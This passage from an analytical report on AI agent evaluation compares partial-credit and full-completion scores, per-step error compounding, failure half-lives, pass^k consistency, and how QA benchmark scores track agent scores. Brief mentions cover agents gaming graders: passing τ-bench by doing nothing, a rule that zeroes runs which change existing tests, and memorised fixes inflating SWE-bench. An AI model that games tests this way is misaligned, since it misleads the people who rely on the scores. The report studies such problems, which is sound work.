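The last column of the table below shows *m*, calculated from the published scores with this formula. The table also includes *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer version of OSWorld with 108 tasks on a desktop computer. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

| Benchmark | Agent | Full completion | Partial credit | Average credit on failed attempts |
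|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNOWS (step fraction) | Comet | 2.7% | 64.7% | 64% |
| KNOWS (step fraction) | GPT-5.5 with screenshots | 0% | 46.7% | 47% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 67.3% | 55% |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 13% |
| WebArena-Pro | Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 75.0% | 34% |

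The gap between partial credit and task completion is widest on KNOWS. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, got almost two-thirds of the steps right but completed only three of the 110 tasks. The other agents completed none. TheAgentCompany's gap looks small partly because its formula halves the credit for unfinished work. Without the halving, Gemini 2.5 Pro would earn about 48% of the available points, and the gap would double from 9 to 18 percentage points.

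Agents mostly rank in the same order on partial credit as on full completion, although agents with similar scores sometimes swap places. In TheAgentCompany, the eight agents that use closed models rank identically on both scores. This is only weak evidence that the choice of score doesn't matter, because full completion makes up half of the partial score.

On WebArena-Pro, two coding agents, Codex (with GPT 6.1 Sol) and Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5.5), each fully completed 62.3% of tasks, while a third agent using Kimi 3.1 Pro completed 60.7%. But the Kimi agent earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Code (73.8% against 73.5%). Similarly, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than one using the small open model Gemma4 26B (25.3% against 22.3%) but earned slightly less partial credit (35.4% against 36.6%). That three-point gap in completion is only nine tasks, so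 another run could easily reverse it.

Different partial scores can rank the same agents differently. On KNOWS, GPT-5.5 working from text alone beat Claude Opus 4.7 with screenshots by 3.9 points on successful checkpoints, but trailed it by 0.6 points on the average checkpoint fraction and by 1.1 on the step fraction.

Progress rate and success rate can rank two models in opposite orders. Ma and colleagues found that CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against 10.0%). They attribute this to the larger model often failing to issue the "finish" command on tasks with tools. They see the case as support for the progress rate, because such habits affect it less. But stopping at the right time is part of an agent's job, so the same case could support using the success rate.

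Partial credit doesn't always separate models better than completion rate does. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, it showed differences among weaker models that completed almost no tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, it made two strong agents look similar. Claude Opus 4.8 earned only about 10% more partial credit than GPT-5.5 but completed over 50% more tasks.

### Why partial credit resembles a QA score

A partial score is an average over items that the grader marks separately, like the share of exam questions a model gets right. The average does not show whether mistakes are spread across many attempts or concentrated in a few, which strongly affects how many attempts are completed in full.

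Imagine three agents that each attempt many tasks with ten equally weighted checkpoints:

- One misses exactly one checkpoint in every attempt. It completes 0% of the tasks.
- One has a 90% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others. It completes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.
- One does everything right in nine attempts out of ten and nothing at all in the tenth. It completes 90%.

All three agents have an average partial score of 0.90. On an exam, the differences between them would hardly matter, because each question stands alone. But for a customer who wants to change flights, the first agent is useless and the third is fairly good.

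Real agents don't pass checkpoints independently. OSWorld 2.0 tasks average about 27 checkpoints. If Claude Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each one, it would complete fewer than one task in a million. It completed about one in five, so its passes must be heavily concentrated in certain tasks. A partial score alone therefore doesn't determine an agent's completion rate. On the longest OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, the models whose results were broken down by task length completed none, even though partial scores stayed high.

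Partial credit only partly resembles a QA score, since an agent still has to use its tools well to earn a checkpoint. But it doesn't measure whether the agent can complete the whole job in a single attempt. QA scores could therefore correlate more closely with partial credit than with full completion, even for the same models and tasks.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the weights are arbitrary. In a project-management task in TheAgentCompany, an agent gets one point for opening the analytics page, three for collecting the right figures and one for posting a summary. Another designer might reasonably give most of the points to the summary, since the manager asked for it. Xu and colleagues had someone who had not written the tasks check that the points matched each checkpoint's importance. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, limits the problem by putting 50–60%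 of the score on the main decision and the required actions in its single-turn tasks. Reporting scores with several weightings, as KNOWS does, also helps. Comet leads on all four KNOWS scores, so it ranks first whichever score a reader prefers.

Some checkpoints are also too easy. In the fare change, an agent that does nothing leaves the spring trip alone and so earns one point out of five. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Mac computers, some checkpoints only confirm that the agent has not damaged existing files, and agents that completed no tasks still scored above zero. The same problem occurred with pass/fail grading in τ-bench, where an agent passed by doing nothing. To guard against this, Vrdoljak and colleagues test each grader before using it. The grader must give 0 to an untouched project, 0 to a change that only adds a comment, and full marks to the author's own solution.

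An agent may also undo its own work. AgentBoard's progress rate records the best state so far, so it can never fall. If an agent moved the customer to tonight's flight and then cancelled the booking by mistake, it would keep its earlier credit. That credit is a reasonable measure of how far the agent got, but it hides the fact that the customer no longer has a seat. OSWorld 2.0 avoids this by checking only the final state.

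Checking the final state also helps because a checklist may not anticipate every good way to do a job. TheAgentCompany can give full credit for a correct final product even if the grader misjudged a step along the way. OSWorld 2.0 lets agents meet its checkpoints in any order. Ma and colleagues instead edited about 5% of their problems so that each had only one sequence of subgoals, which makes scoring easier but removes some of the variety of real work.

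WebArena-Pro uses a series of fallbacks to grade requirements without a single clear-cut result. If a program cannot confirm that the agent met such a requirement, the grader checks the pages the agent visited and the actions it took for evidence, and then uses a language model to read the record.

These fallbacks accept more good solutions but rely more on models' judgment. The WebArena-Pro judge agreed with people on 89.5% of the requirements in a sample. In *Bank-World*'s multi-turn tasks, switching the judge model changed which agent had the most partial credit, but not which had the most full passes. The new leader's margin was 0.005, so this shows only that partial credit can't reliably rank agents whose scores are very close.

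People may also disagree about what counts as progress. For AgentBoard, Ma and colleagues had four of their own team rate 60 attempts at each of eight kinds of task, and the average ratings correlated with the progress rate at more than 0.95. Qin and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.38 between their checklist score and human ratings. Their raters agreed only moderately with one another, and on average gave failed runs 7.88 out of 10, compared with 8.86 for successful ones. AgentBoard's tasks have a fixed sequence of subgoals, which probably made progress easier to judge. Qin and colleagues' raters saw only the log, which did not always show whether the final file was correct.

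Missing evidence also limits the checklist. Qin and colleagues paired successful and failed runs on the same SWE-bench Verified tasks, and both runs got the same checklist score in 58 of 74 pairs.

### What half-finished work is worth

Partial credit can give unusable work a moderate score. One slide deck that Comet produced for KNOWS scored 0.54 on the average checkpoint fraction and 0.59 on the step fraction, but Gill and colleagues judged it practically unusable because its layout was a mess. The stricter successful-checkpoints score, 0.14, reflected the deck's value better.

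ExpertCrowd-SWE handles this problem with two extra rules. A "blocker" is an essential requirement that caps the score, for example at 0.60, if the agent misses it. A "gate" sets the score to 0 if the agent does something that a maintainer would never accept, such as changing the project's existing tests. Blockers capped the score in 274 of the 3,495 runs, and gates set it to 0 in 80. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher, but the ranking would have been the same.

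Partial credit does not show whether unfinished work would save a person time. Five coding-agent setups failed 633 runs on WebArena-Pro, and 375 of those runs earned some credit. In one, the Kimi agent collected the details for a sales order and filled in the form but ran out of steps before saving it, so the user would have found no order in the system. In another, Codex wrote six requested files but did not get all of them into the right folder, and it said in its final message that one was still missing. A person could probably finish that job quickly.

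None of these partial scores measures how long a person would need to finish the work, which depends on which steps failed as well as how many. In the fare change, a missing confirmation message takes a moment to fix. An agent that charges the wrong card also gets four points out of five, but someone has to notice the error, refund the charge and charge the right card.

### When to use each score

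Full completion is the right score when nobody will check or finish the agent's work, or when a partly completed job could do harm. It is also the better choice for testing whether a high QA score means a model can do a whole job.

Partial credit is more useful to developers who want to see where an agent goes wrong or compare models that rarely finish anything. It can also detect changes that leave the final result the same. Qin and colleagues compared pairs of runs with and without a "skill", a set of written instructions for a type of work. Among the 879 pairs in which the agent failed both times, the score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. But agents' runs vary even when nothing changes, and random variation would also produce similar numbers of gains and losses. A developer would need repeated runs to tell whether a particular skill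 had helped.

When a person will take over from the agent, the best score depends on how the work divides up. If each checkpoint is a usable piece, such as one finished slide, the share of successful checkpoints reasonably measures what the person receives. The step fraction is less suitable because ten slides with one serious fault each can score higher than five perfect slides and five blank ones.

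## Why accuracy on single steps does not carry over to whole tasks

Even with a perfect grader, a model that rarely gets a single step wrong can fail most long jobs. Suppose a task has *n* steps that all have to be right, and an agent has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, whatever happened on the others. Then:

chance of success = *p*ⁿ

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
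|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% on GPQA Diamond means answering about two more questions correctly. The same increase in per-step accuracy raises the success rate on a 50-step task from about one in three to three in five, assuming that every step must succeed and errors are independent.

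At 98% accuracy per step, an agent makes an average of one error every 50 steps, so it will probably make at least one in a 50-step task. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the agent can finish half the time, from 34 steps at 98% to 69 at 99%. At 99.9%, it can finish a 693-step task half the time. On a question-answering benchmark, going from 98% to 99.9% raises the score by less than two points.

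Exam scores would be just as low if passing required every answer to be correct. A model that answers 96% of questions correctly would answer 50 randomly chosen questions without a mistake only about 13% of the time.

But the formula can't convert a QA score into an agent score. GPQA questions are much harder than most of the steps in changing a flight, so a model's accuracy on those steps may be well above its GPQA score. GPQA also doesn't test skills such as writing a valid tool call, where accuracy could be lower. And *n* is hard to determine because many actions don't have to be right, since an agent that opens the wrong page, for example, can usually go back.

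The formula also ranks models by their per-step accuracy, whatever the task length. Compounding can therefore explain why a model's agent score is far below its QA score. The two tests sometimes rank models differently, and compounding can explain that only if the steps require skills that the QA test doesn't measure.

### Sudden jumps

When accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, success on a 50-step task rises only from 0.5% to 8%, but a further rise to 99% per step brings it to 61%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like little progress on whole tasks for a long time, followed by a sudden jump.

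Researchers had reported that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly once language models reached a certain size. One was multi-digit arithmetic, where an answer counted only if every digit was right. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, and found that performance improved smoothly as models got larger. They concluded that the choice of score had produced the apparent jump.

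The jump in full completion still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer, because a customer may get nothing from an agent that does 45 out of 50 steps correctly. The argument is more useful to forecasters, who may see progress in a smoother measure, such as partial credit, before full completion starts to rise.

### Errors that the agent repairs

The basic formula assumes that a single error ruins the attempt. Suppose instead that the agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors. The chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so:

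chance of success = (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If an agent gets 98% of steps right, repairing 80% of its errors lowers the chance of an unrepaired error from 2% to 0.4% per step and raises its success rate on 50-step tasks from 36% to 82%. Without repairs, the agent would need 99.6% accuracy per step to do as well.

Agents repair many mistakes. In function-calling tests by Rezaeian and colleagues, at least 47% of the GPT-5.4 agent's runs included an invalid call but still succeeded.

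In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents recover from faults outside their control, such as timeouts and server errors. Most of the 15 models kept nearly all of their accuracy. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then made up to three attempts at recovery itself. Only about 2% of calls would therefore have returned a fault to the agent, which makes the test milder than the 20% rate suggests.

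An agent also has to notice an error before it can repair it. A timeout is obvious from the tool's output, but a fee charged to the wrong card is not. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. Some errors cannot be undone, so *r* is zero for those steps. If five of the 50 steps in the example were irreversible, the success rate would fall from 82% to 75%.

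Checking also cannot supply an ability that the model lacks. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tested a method that looks for errors while a model is still reasoning, without further training. The study grouped problems by how often the model had solved them in repeated runs without the method. For Qwen3-30B, the largest gains came on problems it had solved inconsistently. Gains were generally smaller on problems that a model had always or never solved, although a Gemma model improved even on problems it had never solved in those runs. These were reasoning problems rather than tool tasks, so the size of the gains may not carry over to agents.

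### Errors that come together

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but real agents' errors cluster in certain tasks, as the OSWorld 2.0 scores showed. For the same average accuracy per step, clustering raises the task success rate. For example, on 50-step tasks, an agent might get every step right in 90% of tasks but only 80% of steps right in the rest, perhaps because those involve an unfamiliar tool. Its accuracy per step averages 98%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 36% of the tasks, but it completes 90%.

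One error can also cause others. An agent that misreads a departure time may choose the wrong policy rule, quote the wrong fee and then charge it. These later errors make recovery harder, because the agent has to find and undo four mistakes instead of one. They don't lower the success rate when the first error can't be repaired, because the attempt has already failed.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and concludes that competence at separate skills does not reliably add up to success on whole tasks. One example is TravelPlanner, where a model plans a trip of several days under many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it satisfied individual constraints far more often. Later systems that combined reasoning models with external checking programs reached about 65%. Adding constraints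 lowers the chance of success much as adding steps does, and the external checks help systems recover from errors.

Albayaydh and colleagues also found that failure grows non-linearly with task length. That would happen even if an agent's accuracy per step stayed constant, because *p*ⁿ is non-linear. To find out whether agents get worse during a task, researchers have to measure accuracy at each step.

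### Failure rates and human time

Since steps are hard to count, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length by the time a skilled person would need. The data came from METR, an organization that tests AI models, which had run agents on 170 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human time. If *h* is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is:

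*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent's chance of success falls with task length according to the formula for radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The *p*ⁿ argument gives the same curve if a task consists of many small steps that must all succeed. Ord's version assumes only that the chance of success depends on total human time, so that one 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row. The steps don't need to be equal or even identifiable.

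Under this model, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% of the time on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The shorter tasks were about a quarter as long, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data.

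METR used a logistic curve instead:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The extra parameter, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the 80% length is exactly a quarter of the 50% length, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results suggest. The two curves are similar for tasks near or below the half-life but differ greatly for much longer ones:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, β = 1 |
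|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of *h* | 92% | 89% |
| *h* | 50% | 50% |
| Twice *h* | 25% | 33% |
| Eight times *h* | 0.4% | 11% |

Ord judged that both curves fit METR's data about equally well, and preferred the constant rate because it is simpler. He also took the constant rate as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 after seeing the data fitted with a more general curve, which allowed the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. For every model, the best fit had a falling rate. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, but noted that the logistic curve fit slightly better. The choice of curve matters a great deal for reliable work, because the length of task that an agent could complete 99% of the time was 20 times longer on the logistic curve than on the new one. The data could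 not show which curve was right.

The failure rate may also only appear to fall. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and that the agent's failure rate is constant within each group. It would complete about 47% of the one-hour tasks and 44% of the two-hour tasks, because it would fail nearly all the hard tasks at both lengths and its success on the easy ones would barely change. A single constant failure rate across all tasks would predict only 22% at two hours (47% squared), so the agent would seem to become more reliable after the first hour. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

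Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from a collection of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Zhao also showed that repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish this explanation from failure rates that change during a task. If the rates are constant within tasks, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. Two successes should be less common than that if the rates fall during a task, and more common if they rise.

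When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. The older data release gave some evidence of a rising rate for its five strongest models. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising rate in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks whose times came from actual human attempts.

Even the stronger result depends on untested assumptions, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate could mean that agents' errors build up as they work, or that long tasks are harder for agents than expected from the time humans take to do them. METR's data is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because it never includes the same task at two lengths.

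### One success or eight

An agent's average score also hides how its successes are distributed. Let *q* be the chance that an agent succeeds on a particular task. Two measures describe what happens over *k* attempts at the same task:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of *q*ᵏ

The first is the chance of at least one success, and the second is the chance that every attempt succeeds. Two agents with the same average can have completely different results:

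| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks and never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The second agent is better for a programmer who can run it eight times and has a good test for picking the working version. The first is better for an airline, because eight customers with the same simple request should all get the right flight. The airline can learn which requests the agent handles and send the rest to human staff.

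*Pass@k vs Pass^k*, an online guide, estimates pass^k as (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, where *c* of *n* attempts succeeded. Evaluators have to calculate this for each task and then average the results. Applying the formula to the average success rate across tasks instead would give both agents in the table a pass^8 of 0.4%. The estimate is slightly too high when there are few runs. For an agent that succeeds in four of five runs, it gives a pass^2 of 64%, but only six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the better estimate is 60%.

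Real agents fall between the two cases in the table. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, agents either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. But much unreliability remains. In another analysis Zhao cites, requiring four successes in a row shortened the task length that agents could complete half the time by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4.

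### How consistent agents are

τ-bench made pass^k a common measure for agents. In the original 2024 results, a GPT-4o agent succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so the agent must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

More recently, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran each model five times on GAIA's 165 validation tasks and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks, leaving out 24 airline tasks in which other researchers had found errors. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, but results still varied between runs. Small rounding differences in the computation can change a model's output.

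Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2*q* − 1)², with *q* estimated from the five runs. It is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time on every task. An error in an early version of the formula gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs agreed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction, which appears in the final paper.

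The Princeton tables don't list pass^k, but you can calculate pass^2 from average success and outcome consistency. The table below lists pass^2 for four of the 13 agents in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Average success | Outcome consistency | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.77 | 76% |
| 80.8% | 0.65 | 70% |
| 78.5% | 0.50 | 63% |
| 59.2% | 0.65 | 48% |

The agents in the second and third rows differ by only three successes in 130 runs, but by about seven points on pass^2. There are only 26 tasks, so inconsistent results on one or two of them could account for much of that gap.

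Five runs are too few to measure pass^8 directly, but the top agent's figures imply a value between about 44% and 71%, before allowing for the small number of tasks. That is well above GPT-4o's 2024 result, although the comparison is rough because GPT-4o was tested on retail tasks, some of which may have been flawed. In that range, an agent that averages 83% would still fail at least once in eight attempts on about three to six of every ten tasks.

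Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. This conclusion depends partly on their definition of reliability, which they deliberately separate from accuracy, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard have the same outcome consistency, 0.84. But their pass^2 scores, by the same calculation, are about 8% and 74%, so the second agent is far more reliable for someone who needs a task done correctly twice.

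Higher accuracy does not always make an agent more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents also tended to take similar actions on each run but in a different order. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning considerably lowered some models' scores, especially on GAIA.

Consistent success is rarer on harder tasks. In the ExpertCrowd-SWE programming tests, Vrdoljak and colleagues found that only 26 of 699 model-task pairs earned full marks on every run. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks on all five runs.

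### Consistency on easy questions

Models can be unreliable even when they are not acting as agents. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The models had no tools, so any inconsistency came from the models rather than from a harness or a changing environment.

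The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't do so every time.

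Comparing a QA score with an agent score often means comparing an average over separate answers with an all-or-nothing result. Requiring consistent answers removes part of that difference. Under that requirement, the five best models lost about 11 points, and some of the weaker models did much worse. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

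These figures probably overstate how unreliable models are on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. An agent that works entirely through text, like the one in the fare change, would avoid most of those errors, but it would still have to get every step right.

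## Across all models, question scores and agent scores rise together

Across the wide range of models that researchers have compared, question scores and agent scores rise together. We would expect this if the improvements that raise a model's question scores also make its individual steps more accurate, though its agent scores could still be much lower.

### Most tests agree on which models are better

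Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks from its database, with at least five models in common for each pair. The median was 0.73. When Epoch sorted the benchmarks into math, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category.

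If question tests and agent tests measured unrelated abilities, a collection that includes both would probably show less agreement than this. But the figure of 0.68 is not a correlation between question tests and agent tests, because the four categories don't isolate agent tests. A coding category can hold both short programming problems and tests in which an agent repairs real software. Many of the pairs that compare a question test with an agent test could also be among the weakest, well below the median. Some correlations rest on so few models that replacing one could change them noticeably.

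Epoch uses this agreement to justify combining benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Correlations between the index and individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These figures are partly circular, because Epoch calculates the index from the same benchmarks.

### One factor in ten tests

Factor analysis, a method that psychologists use on human intelligence tests, looks at all the benchmarks at once. It supposes that each model has a hidden level of general ability, *g*, and that its score on benchmark *j* is:

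*z*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g* + *e*ⱼ

Here *z*ⱼ is the score, measured in standard deviations from the average, *λ*ⱼ is the benchmark's loading, and *e*ⱼ is the part of the score that general ability doesn't explain. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in scores that general ability explains, from none at a loading of 0 to all of it at a loading of 1.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied this method to Artificial Analysis's published scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and a comparison with random data did not support adding a second.

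| Benchmark | What the model does | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers science questions | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves short programming problems | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Writes code for scientific problems | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Answers questions about long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Solves competition math problems | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Follows precise instructions for its answer | 0.861 |
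| Terminal-Bench | Works as an agent on a command line | 0.834 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answers harder MMLU-style questions | 0.825 |
| τ-bench (a later version) | Serves simulated customers as an agent | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert-level academic questions | 0.768 |

Only Terminal-Bench and τ-bench involve an agent using tools. Their loadings are lower than most, but general ability still explains 70% of the variation on Terminal-Bench and 67% on τ-bench. Humanity's Last Exam, a question test, has the lowest loading.

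In this factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For GPQA Diamond, that gives 0.79 with Terminal-Bench, 0.77 with τ-bench and 0.72 with Humanity's Last Exam. By this estimate, GPQA scores predict scores on these two agent benchmarks slightly better than they predict scores on Humanity's Last Exam, another set of hard academic questions.

Still, a correlation of 0.79 leaves room for large errors. A prediction of a model's Terminal-Bench score from its GPQA score alone would typically be off by about 62% of the standard deviation of Terminal-Bench scores across models. If that standard deviation were 20 points, the typical error would be about 12 points.

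Two agent tests are also too few to determine whether agents need a separate ability. If Terminal-Bench and τ-bench both required a skill that the other eight tests don't, an analysis dominated by those eight could easily miss it.

### Predicting agent scores from simpler tests

A stricter test is to predict agent scores before looking at them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried this with the models of 2023:

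1. They collected scores on seven simple benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (school math problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises).
2. They reduced each model's scores to three numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the three numbers into an agent score, leaving out the top 10% of models on each agent benchmark.
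4. They used the curve to predict the scores of the models they had left out.

Those models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. For AgentBoard, Ruan and colleagues predicted the success rate rather than the progress rate. The predictions were accurate, even though the best models scored more than ten points above any they had used to fit the curve.

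This result is impressive but covers only three scores from two models. HumanEval, one of the simple benchmarks, had a large weight in both predictions, and its grader runs the model's code instead of comparing an answer with a key, as an exam would. Being able to write a working program may have mattered more than knowing facts. Researchers have since built proxy benchmarks, such as APTBench and PACE, specifically to predict agent scores.

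In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. They started with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They extended the trend in the best models' ratings to that date, then used a second curve to convert the expected rating into agent scores. The forecast uses no question-answering benchmark, but it is still relevant because an Elo rating reflects how good a model's answers are, not whether it can finish a job.

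Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best public ones:

| Benchmark | Simple harness | Best public harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The two columns differ because the harness has a large effect on scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one, so no measure of the model alone could predict both scores.

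In their higher forecast for SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. By mid-2026, according to the site gentic.news, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 88.6% and Claude Fable 5 about 95%, so the forecast date was at most a few months too early.

However, some of that 95% can't reflect sound engineering. OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that passes 475 must have passed at least about 57 flawed ones. Memorized fixes may have helped the score reach the forecast.

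The forecast's only input was also a date. Any quantity that rises steadily with time could have replaced Elo as the intermediate step, so an accurate forecast is only weak evidence that models that answer questions well also perform well as agents.

### Models years apart differ in everything

Release date confounds all the correlations so far. Developers train newer models with more computing power and better methods, which improve nearly every score. Scores on two tests can therefore correlate strongly across all models even if they don't correlate at all among models released around the same time.

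Suppose researchers test nine models, three from each of three years. On both a question test and an agent test, every model beats all the models from earlier years. But within each year, the two tests rank the three models in opposite orders, so the best at answering questions is the worst agent. The rank correlation is −1 within each year but 0.80 across all nine models, which is higher than Epoch's median.

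Epoch AI points out that the METR scores it used run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

Comparing models from the same period can reduce the effect. Krakauer (2026) did this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* by applying principal component analysis to the MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval benchmarks.

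| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline to the arrival of models that specialize in reasoning. But the last row includes only four models, and by then the best scores on some of these tests were close to the maximum, so there was little real difference left to measure. None of the four tests involves an agent, so the decline doesn't show that question scores and agent scores became less correlated.

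The eight models in the first row were released within about a year of each other, yet their scores on the tests agreed almost perfectly. Differences in the models' age therefore can't be the only reason for the agreement.

Model size may also explain why the scores rise together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied a large set of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was probably a stand-in for model size. When Kearns accounted for size separately, that factor disappeared. The narrower abilities that remained predicted scores on held-out tests better than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

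Question scores predict other question scores better than release date does. Before making their agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues tested several predictors on 38 models and six benchmarks, using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. The predictions missed by about 14.6 percentage points using release date, 10.2 using training compute, 8.0 using Elo ratings, and 6.8 using the first component of the other benchmark scores. All six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, test single answers, so the results are not direct evidence about agents.

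More training may contribute to the shared trend by improving both question answering and work as an agent. In that case, a high question score is a sign of a better agent. A company choosing between a 2023 model and a 2026 model can rely on either kind of test, but the correlation across all models is much less helpful for choosing among several models released this autumn.

### What is left after general capability

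Researchers can also use statistical methods to remove general capability and study the remaining differences. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind Epoch's index of 39 benchmarks. The analysis kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

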